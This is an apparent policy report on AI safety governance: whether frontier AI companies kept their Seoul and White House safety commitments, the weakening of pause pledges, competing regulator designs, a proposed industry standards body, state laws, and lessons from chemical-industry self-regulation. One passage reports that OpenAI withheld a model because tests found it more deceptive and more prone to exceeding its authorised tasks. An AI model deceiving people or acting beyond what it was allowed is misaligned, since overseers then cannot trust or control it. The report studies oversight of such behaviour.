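In May 2024, 16 organisations signed a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA has archived the text of the promise as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each signer would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, with examples, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. If a company changed its approach, it would publicly explain why.

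The deadline makes the first part easy to score. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three signers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed policies before the Seoul summit. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with policies, ten of them from the original 16 signers. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last days before the French summit opened on 10 February.

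This is some of the best evidence that a shared commitment made AI companies do something new. Nine companies published their first frameworks, many of them just before the agreed deadline. The three frameworks published before the Seoul announcement shouldn't count towards this effect, although Google DeepMind published its own only four days before the announcement and may have been preparing for it.

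Not everyone kept the promise. xAI published a draft on the day the French summit opened and said it would finish within three months, but took about six. Mistral and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul, but more than two years later the Future of Life Institute was still telling both to publish a full framework (*AI Safety Index*, 2026).

Assessments of the documents themselves have been fairly harsh. In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI compared them with good risk management in other industries, and no company scored above 35 per cent. The Index found in 2026 that leading companies had published fuller frameworks, partly because legal deadlines were approaching, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Its reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives'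 agreement. They found that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisers, and that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

Some of these faults also affect whether a company has kept its commitment. The Seoul text says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies will set out what they do if it has. A company whose framework leaves either of these unclear has only partly kept its promise, even if it published the framework on time.

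At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers also promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. Neither promise is mainly about severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such usage data in 2025, so either could claim to have kept the first promise by continuing to publish it.

### Grading practice instead of promises

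Unlike the White House study, the Future of Life Institute's Index mainly assesses whether a company's safety practices are good enough, whatever the company promised. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June.

The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but xAI did not, for the first time since the Index began. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They used absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A, or an F. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

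| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The companies scored worst on "existential safety", which means how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Six companies failed in this area. The companies did best at sharing information, which also takes less effort than working out how to control such an AI.

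The Index is more current than the White House study and takes quality into account, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody can recalculate a grade as they can with Wang and colleagues' marks. The institute also has to assume that the companies' reports are truthful.

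Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk from AI, and that several of its experts share that concern. This affects at least two indicators. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute published. A company could reasonably disagree with that call and still be careful. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers add the safety controls. But customers can also remove those controls, so this is only a partial defence.

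These objections are a reason not to give much weight to the difference between a C and a C+. They matter less for the larger gaps, because two favorable indicators out of 37 would not be enough to raise DeepSeek to Anthropic's level.

### When a company changes the promise

A company that keeps six of its ten promises scores 60 per cent. If it deletes the four it has broken, it scores 100 per cent without changing its behaviour. A scorer therefore needs to keep the original wording, compare each new version with it, and record separately whether each promise has been strengthened, weakened or deleted.

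It also helps to record when a company changed a commitment and whether it explained the change. A promise to stop at a danger threshold doesn't restrict a company while its models are far below the threshold. If the company removes the promise as its models get close, the promise will have protected nobody, even though the company never broke it.

According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. The Index's experts described such changes as moving the goalposts.

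Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its promise had been the best known. In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The third version of the policy, in February 2026, no longer committed the company to do this regardless of what others did. Anthropic kept a much narrower promise to delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised regular public risk reports, including those METR reviewed in 2026.

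Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. The first argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and presumably benefited from the trust it created. People who joined or supported the company because of that promise have good reason to feel let down.

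A weakened promise needs its own test. The Seoul commitment not to develop a model above the threshold has no exception for what competitors do, but the same document lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. A fair scorer would credit Anthropic for explaining the change and still record that the promise had become weaker.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

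The signatories included people who want AI to develop faster and people who want it to slow down, so they probably would not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. One of them was Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. His signature is consistent with the institute's Index, which had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier but given it only a C+.

### A model that OpenAI held back

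OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

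The delay is better evidence than a published framework, because a standard seems to have changed an expensive decision. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so it could have decided differently and outsiders might never have known. It also had commercial reasons to wait. Few businesses would want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. The delay was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

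The comparison with Anthropic shows how hard it is to predict a company's conduct from its promises. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but in November it delayed its next model. OpenAI also held back a model after weakening its own pledge. A company that weakens a promise may still show restraint, but outsiders can no longer know in advance when it will, or say that it has broken its word if it doesn't.

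### Which promises companies keep

The White House study gives the clearest picture of which promises companies keep, because it applied the same indicators to all 16 of them.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 of 16 |
| Say which uses are inappropriate | 15 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
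| Set up rewards for finding weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour | 4 of 16 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Companies most often keep promises that are easy to keep and useful to them. A company that describes its model's abilities is also advertising the model, and a list of forbidden uses gives it some legal protection. Joining a forum takes little more than a signature and some staff time, whereas testing for every listed risk is expensive and may reveal a reason to delay a launch.

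A shared technical standard also seems to help. Eight of the companies made models that produce sound or images, and they averaged 84 per cent on labelling the output. Six of them sat on the steering committee of the same industry labelling standard, so they could adopt a method they had helped design and their peers were also using.

Part of the pattern comes from the method, however. Since Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, promises that companies keep publicly were bound to score better than those they keep privately. The low score for securing model weights may therefore exaggerate how much worse companies did on that promise than on others. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the low score on rewards for finding weaknesses, because a reward works only if people know about it. It seems more likely that many companies were reluctant to pay outsiders to find flaws that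 could embarrass them.

The Seoul commitments fit this pattern. Most of the leading developers published a framework, which they could do alone, by a known date, and without delaying a product. Keeping the promise to stop at a threshold could make a company lose its lead, and four of the developers weakened their own versions of that promise before anyone could see whether they would keep it.

If the White House accord of September 2026 follows the same pattern, its six signatories will appoint auditors and board committees fairly quickly but will be slower to let an auditor's findings delay a launch. Anyone who plans to score the accord should write the indicators now, save a copy of the text, and record which of the promised practices each company already had in September. Recording those practices takes a few days and becomes much harder once the companies have updated their websites.

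## Choosing who enforces: an industry body or the law

Nobody can use the White House accord to fine any of its six signatories for breaking it, or to stop a release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the president's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials were considering whether to make the accord binding.

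A self-regulatory body or a public authority with legal powers could enforce promises like these. Most serious proposals mix the two, and they differ in who pays, who decides and what happens to a company that refuses.

### Three chief executives, three regulators

In the summer of 2026, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman published plans for regulating frontier AI within about five weeks of one another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans and found a lot of agreement. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, the United States to set the terms, and most AI products to be left alone. But each based his plan on a different existing regulator.

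| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator he would copy | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Mostly taxpayers, if it follows the FAA | Member governments, if it follows the IAEA |
| Who decides | A standards body under federal oversight | The federal government, using outside tests | An international forum led by the United States |
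| What happens to a firm that refuses | Nothing at first; later it might lose access to the market | The government could block its model from the start | It could lose access to frontier models and markets |

FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Hassabis's version would first review models that developers volunteered, and passing could later become a condition of sale. He wanted the industry to provide most of the money because testing needs highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

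In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could run the tests.

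A regulator modeled on the FAA would still risk depending on the industry. The FAA has the power to ground an aircraft, but it first has to learn that something is wrong with it. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Altman's forum would certify countries as well as companies. The IAEA's experience shows why such a forum needs leverage. Its inspectors check what countries declare about their nuclear material, but the agency can only report violations to the UN Security Council and cannot punish anyone. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Altman would use access to American models and markets as leverage, which might persuade a country that wants to buy AI but would have much less effect on China, which builds its own.

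The three plans could fit together, since a federal agency could rely on an industry-funded tester and an international forum could adopt the same standards. They differ mainly on whether the government should have the final say. The government was already intervening without a settled procedure. Axios reports that fears of cyberattacks led it to restrict or delay access to frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Companies may have wanted a regulator partly because they preferred published rules to sudden interventions.

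### What gives FINRA its power

FINRA oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them. The industry pays its costs, which are over a billion dollars a year. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so most of FINRA's power comes from a statute, even though it looks like self-regulation.

To adopt a new rule, FINRA generally has to submit a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates American securities markets. The SEC publishes the draft for comment and can reject it. FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Its examiners can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can ban a broker from the industry for refusing.

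If FINRA finds a violation, it can fine, suspend or expel the firm. Expulsion ends the firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can bring its own cases, so a firm gains little by persuading FINRA alone to be lenient.

FINRA imposed about $60 million in fines in 2024, down from nearly $90 million in 2023. In a typical year it also suspends or bans several hundred people and expels a few firms. In March 2025 it fined two companies in the Robinhood group, which runs a popular trading app, $26 million for failures that included weak checks against money laundering, and ordered $3.75 million in compensation for customers. The fine was just under 1 per cent of the group's 2024 revenue. A large firm can probably tolerate a fine of that size, but even a small fine has some force because FINRA can also expel firms.

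FINRA has also missed very large frauds. Allen Stanford's companies took about $7 billion from investors by selling fake certificates of deposit, partly through a brokerage that was a FINRA member. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that its predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that they had authority over the certificates. Government supervision gave investors a second chance of catching the fraud, but the SEC also failed to stop it in time. Its inspector general found that SEC examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme since 1997, but the agency did not shut him down until 2009.

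In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body should not have that power over a company without government supervision. Congress could give an AI industry body modeled on FINRA the power to close a company's business, but it would probably also have to give a public agency the power to review those decisions before they took effect.

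### A federal plan becomes a private one

Hassabis's proposal nearly got federal support. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and drafted an executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese financial journalist 李, says the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft order lacked enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

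On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to create a standards body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

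Most public information about the plan comes from The Information's anonymous sources, whose account other outlets have repeated. No one seems to have reported a launch by early December, and the plan may have changed since September.

Under the plans at the time, the Standards Authority would support outside tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary promises, which would help with vague ones like those they made to the White House in 2023. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing institute, already does some testing, but some planners doubted that the institute had enough resources.

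The people under discussion for chief executive or chair included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not yet approached all of them.

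Barnes and Christiano know the subject unusually well, but either appointment would need rules on conflicts of interest. METR would probably want the Authority's certification, so Barnes, its founder, could be helping write the standards that METR had to meet. Christiano would be advising on standards for a company whose parent foundation he helps govern.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
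|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None; three companies' own plan |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that trade for the public | Undecided; Meta and many open-model developers expected to be outside the first assessments |
| Who approves the rules | Usually the SEC, after public comment | No government approval |
| Inspections | At least every four years, with power to demand documents | Support for outside tests; its own testing undecided |
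| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | None announced |
| Funding | The industry, over $1 billion a year | Mostly the industry, in Hassabis's original proposal |

The Standards Authority would therefore resemble FINRA mainly in its funding and some of its tasks. Even if the founders added the power to expel members, it would matter much less than FINRA's. A broker outside FINRA cannot lawfully serve the public, but an AI company outside the Authority could keep selling the same model. Customers might care about the lost certificate. Government departments could also refuse to buy uncertified models, which would give the private standard some government backing without a new regulator.

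### Speed, expertise and the companies outside

The best argument for an industry body is that it could start work soon. Amodei has written that Congress can take several years to act, and AI could become vastly more capable in that time. Three companies can agree on a format for incident reports in a few weeks and revise it when it doesn't work. Lehane cited the airlines as companies that help one another on safety.

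An industry body can also hire people whom government would struggle to pay. This is a reason for the industry to provide money and staff, but it doesn't require giving companies the final say. For example, Congress could charge developers a fee to pay for independent testers.

Occasionally a private body can constrain companies that don't want to join. After Senate hearings on violent video games, American publishers created the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994. Participation is voluntary, but console makers and most large shops will not accept unrated games, so a publisher that refuses loses most of its customers. In 2000 the FTC sent children to try to buy games rated for people aged 17 and over, and 85 per cent succeeded. By 2011 only 13 per cent did. The FTC's repeated checks probably helped by showing which shops were ignoring the ratings.

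Something similar could work for AI if the large cloud companies refused to host models without a certificate. But a group of developers that organised such a refusal could face an antitrust case, and a developer with its own data centres could ignore it.

Companies outside the founding group worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned whose interests the rules would protect. Cohere competes with these laboratories and so has a stake in the rules, but its concern is reasonable because the Standards Authority would define which models count as "frontier", and its founders might define the term to include a rival's model and exclude some of their own.

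Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture. Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller developers or less capable models. That reply is less convincing as a defence of a private standards body, because such a body could exempt a small company this year and subject it to the rules later without ever giving it a vote.

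Sacks also opposes a government regulator, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the Department of Motor Vehicles, an agency Americans associate with long queues. He predicts that China would not adopt the same limits and would move ahead while models waited for approval. Kahn replies that San Francisco heavily regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about delay, because a restaurant that opens a month late doesn't lose its market to a foreign rival. Congress could reduce the delay by giving the regulator a deadline for each decision and enough staff to meet it.

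An industry body's lack of power over non-members is harder to fix. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes Amodei's warning in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single defector could endanger the public. Amodei's company was helping to plan the Standards Authority, yet he apparently sees self-regulation as only part of the answer.

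李 reports a different worry from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety association. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. The Standards Authority could answer this criticism early by publishing one finding that costs a founding company money.

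### How voluntary practices became law

Legislators often find it easier to require a practice that several companies already follow. The practice has a name, its approximate cost is known, and those companies have less reason to object. Many of the first laws on frontier AI developed this way.

| Voluntary practice | Laws and codes that took it up | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework for severe risks | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A duty to follow the published framework |
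| Telling others about serious incidents | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice | Deadlines, such as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Inviting outsiders to check | Illinois's SB 315 and the EU Code of Practice | Yearly audits in Illinois; adequate access, information and time for evaluators under the EU Code |

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the clearest evidence of a connection between industry practice and law. The legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent and inadequate to protect the public. It therefore made the practice a legal duty. Anthropic supported the bill and later the laws in New York and Illinois.

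SB 53 also lets developers weaken a promise shortly before it would restrict them, as the voluntary frameworks did. A company must follow its framework, but may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

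In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) points out that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. For example, an official who asks for the details missing from a vague incident report sets a higher standard than the law's text alone does.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would also have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law before signing it that December. Illinois then went further on outside checks. From January 2028, SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

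An auditor has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or that a company could pay for its auditor but not choose it. Either method would remove much of this incentive. Companies may object that audits expose their secrets. In a 2026 pilot, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller models inside a secure computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The pilot did not verify everything, because Google could not make all of its code available for inspection, but it suggests that a model can be seriously tested without exposing a company's secrets.

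The EU combines a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with a compulsory law, the AI Act. This gives it some of the flexibility of self-regulation while still binding companies that refuse to sign the code. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and civil society groups. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with Anthropic's August revenue, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion.

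Britain is still at an earlier stage. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out practices that developers urgently need, without trying to make them compulsory. The institute hopes they will later inform formal technical standards.

Together these cases suggest that voluntary practices can shape a law, but that the law will mostly require what companies have already accepted. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a much tougher California bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Large parts of the industry opposed it. The laws that followed in California and New York mainly require disclosure. Voluntary frameworks may have made these laws achievable and also made stricter ones look less necessary.

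### Using promises to argue against regulation

A company might regulate itself to avoid a law because doing so can lower its expected costs. Suppose a strict law would cost the company $100 million and has a 60 per cent chance of passing, so its expected cost is $60 million. A voluntary programme costs $20 million and reduces the chance of the law to 30 per cent. With the programme, the company expects to pay $50 million, so the programme is worth having even if it doesn't increase sales. If political interest fades and the chance of the law falls to 10 per cent without the programme, the company saves money by dropping it.

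Something like this seems to have happened in online advertising. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a privacy law covering companies that track people across websites. The companies had formed the Network Advertising Initiative, which promised to let people opt out. In 2001 a new FTC chairman stopped asking for the law, and within a few years the initiative had shrunk from about a dozen members to as few as two. It grew again later in the decade, when the FTC renewed its interest.

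Self-regulation can still reduce harm when companies adopt it to avoid a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in 2000 that American factories had cut their toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and where the threat of new laws was presumably greater. In their model, avoiding a law can leave everybody better off, because companies reduce pollution and nobody pays for a political fight. Because the threat of a law matters, companies' promises are most reliable while legislators remain willing to pass one.

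Promises can also weaken the demand for a law. In a 2019 study, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz described modest voluntary programmes by companies to American voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Wide participation in a shared commitment on AI makes the commitment more effective, but may also make people more willing to accept it in place of a law.

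Some advocates have explicitly proposed voluntary cooperation as a substitute for binding rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU rely on codes of conduct for general-purpose AI models. The EU mostly rejected the proposal and kept binding rules. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. That August it asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

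OpenAI had a reasonable argument about duplication, because a company gains little from describing the same test in three formats. But the EU Code is backed by law, and an agreement with a federal agency is a weaker substitute because the company or a new administration can end it. The proposal would have let a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty, which is what critics of self-regulation fear.

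The White House's treatment of the Standards Authority is another warning, because it told the companies to agree among themselves first and so made their cooperation a condition of further government action. The government can therefore wait for as long as the companies negotiate. But in the same period the leaders of all three companies asked for legislation, and Lehane said OpenAI would support whatever bipartisan measure on catastrophic risks could pass. This evidence fits a mixture of motives better than a plan to prevent regulation altogether. A company's lobbying when a particular bill comes to a vote will be better evidence of its motives than its general support for rules.

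### What Congress is considering

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill would have set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

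By 4 December there were three major proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues write that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a major change from the original FRONTIER Act.

The revised FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations check developers but would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version. The MONITOR Act would also use independent organisations, and it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

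The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before public release or internal use. Developers would have to meet the government's safety standards, and would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people. CAISI could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. This would make pacing a legal duty, so rivals would no longer have to trust one another's promises or negotiate a limit that might break antitrust law. One Republican, Celeste Maloy, supports the draft. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

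Amodei's November essay proposes five principles that overlap considerably with the SAFE AI Act. As Stanton describes them, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would have to test the models, and embedded evaluators would have access to every frontier developer. The other two principles would limit AI that improves itself without human involvement and the pace of progress across the industry.

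Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block a model's deployment. In November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use too. The change makes sense if the most dangerous period comes before release, when a company is already using a model to build the next one. The broader power would also give officials far more influence over a company's research, so Amodei wanted a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

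The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but experts Stanton interviewed disagreed about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate.

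Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in early 2027, most of it would not apply until well into 2028. The Standards Authority could be useful in the meantime if it published its tests and incident rules in a form a regulator could adopt. Its founders could also say in advance that they would support making those rules compulsory for companies that refused to join.

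## Measuring whether harm fell: evidence from other industries

The Standards Authority for AI has no track record yet, but chemical makers, nuclear operators and airlines have run their own safety schemes for decades. In some of these industries, people have counted accidents, pollution or deaths long enough to estimate what the schemes achieved.

### How to estimate an effect on harm

Suppose an industry association starts a safety programme, and its members' accidents fall from 10 in the year before to 7 in the year after. The association will probably announce a 30 per cent improvement. But over the same period, accidents at similar companies that did not join fell from 10 to 8, perhaps because everybody bought better equipment. Without the programme, the members would presumably have had about 8 accidents too. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 1, not 3:

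(7 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −1

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It is reliable only if accidents among members and non-members would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Nobody can prove that, but researchers can check whether the two groups' accident numbers rose and fell together in earlier years.

Comparing changes also helps when safer companies are more likely to join. For example, members might have 6 accidents a year and non-members 10, both before and after the programme began. Someone who looked only at the later year would credit the programme with a gap that already existed. Comparing changes corrects for this, but not for companies that join because they are already improving faster than others, which makes a programme look better than it is. Companies may also join because they expect trouble and want protection, which makes the programme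 look worse than it is.

To deal with this, researchers look for an "instrument", something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other effect on its accidents. For example, companies near the association's office might join more often because the meetings are convenient. If they then had fewer accidents than similar companies further away, the programme would be the most likely reason. It is hard to find a factor that has no other effect on accidents.

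Chance also affects the estimate. If accidents happen independently, a yearly total of about 10 will often vary by 3 in either direction. The estimate above combines four such totals, so it could easily be wrong by 6, and an effect of 1 accident would be far too small to detect. Convincing studies usually need data on hundreds of accidents.

### Chemicals: one programme, two results

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' trust in chemical companies was already declining, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. At the end of the 1980s, the main American trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as ways to prevent pollution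 and run plants safely. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress in a yearly report that the chief executive had to sign. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

In 2000, King and Lenox tested whether members of a chemical industry program had become cleaner, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*. They used the reports on toxic emissions that factories must send to the US government, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared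 each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak, because only companies that joined or left during the period could reveal an effect.

Emissions across the whole industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over those years, so a typical member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction since joining. Progress sped up after the programme began, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, their comparison understates the programme's benefit, because non-members, the comparison group, also benefited.

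Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to account for companies' reasons for joining a self-regulation program. One of these variables was the characteristics of a company's other plants. They illustrate this in an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a New Jersey plant might persuade the whole company to join, but would not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant. Any change in Louisiana is then more likely to come from membership.

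They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. Their draft had reported smaller increases, and only in some versions of the analysis. The conclusion that the programme failed to reduce pollution is therefore safer than any specific estimate of how much it raised it.

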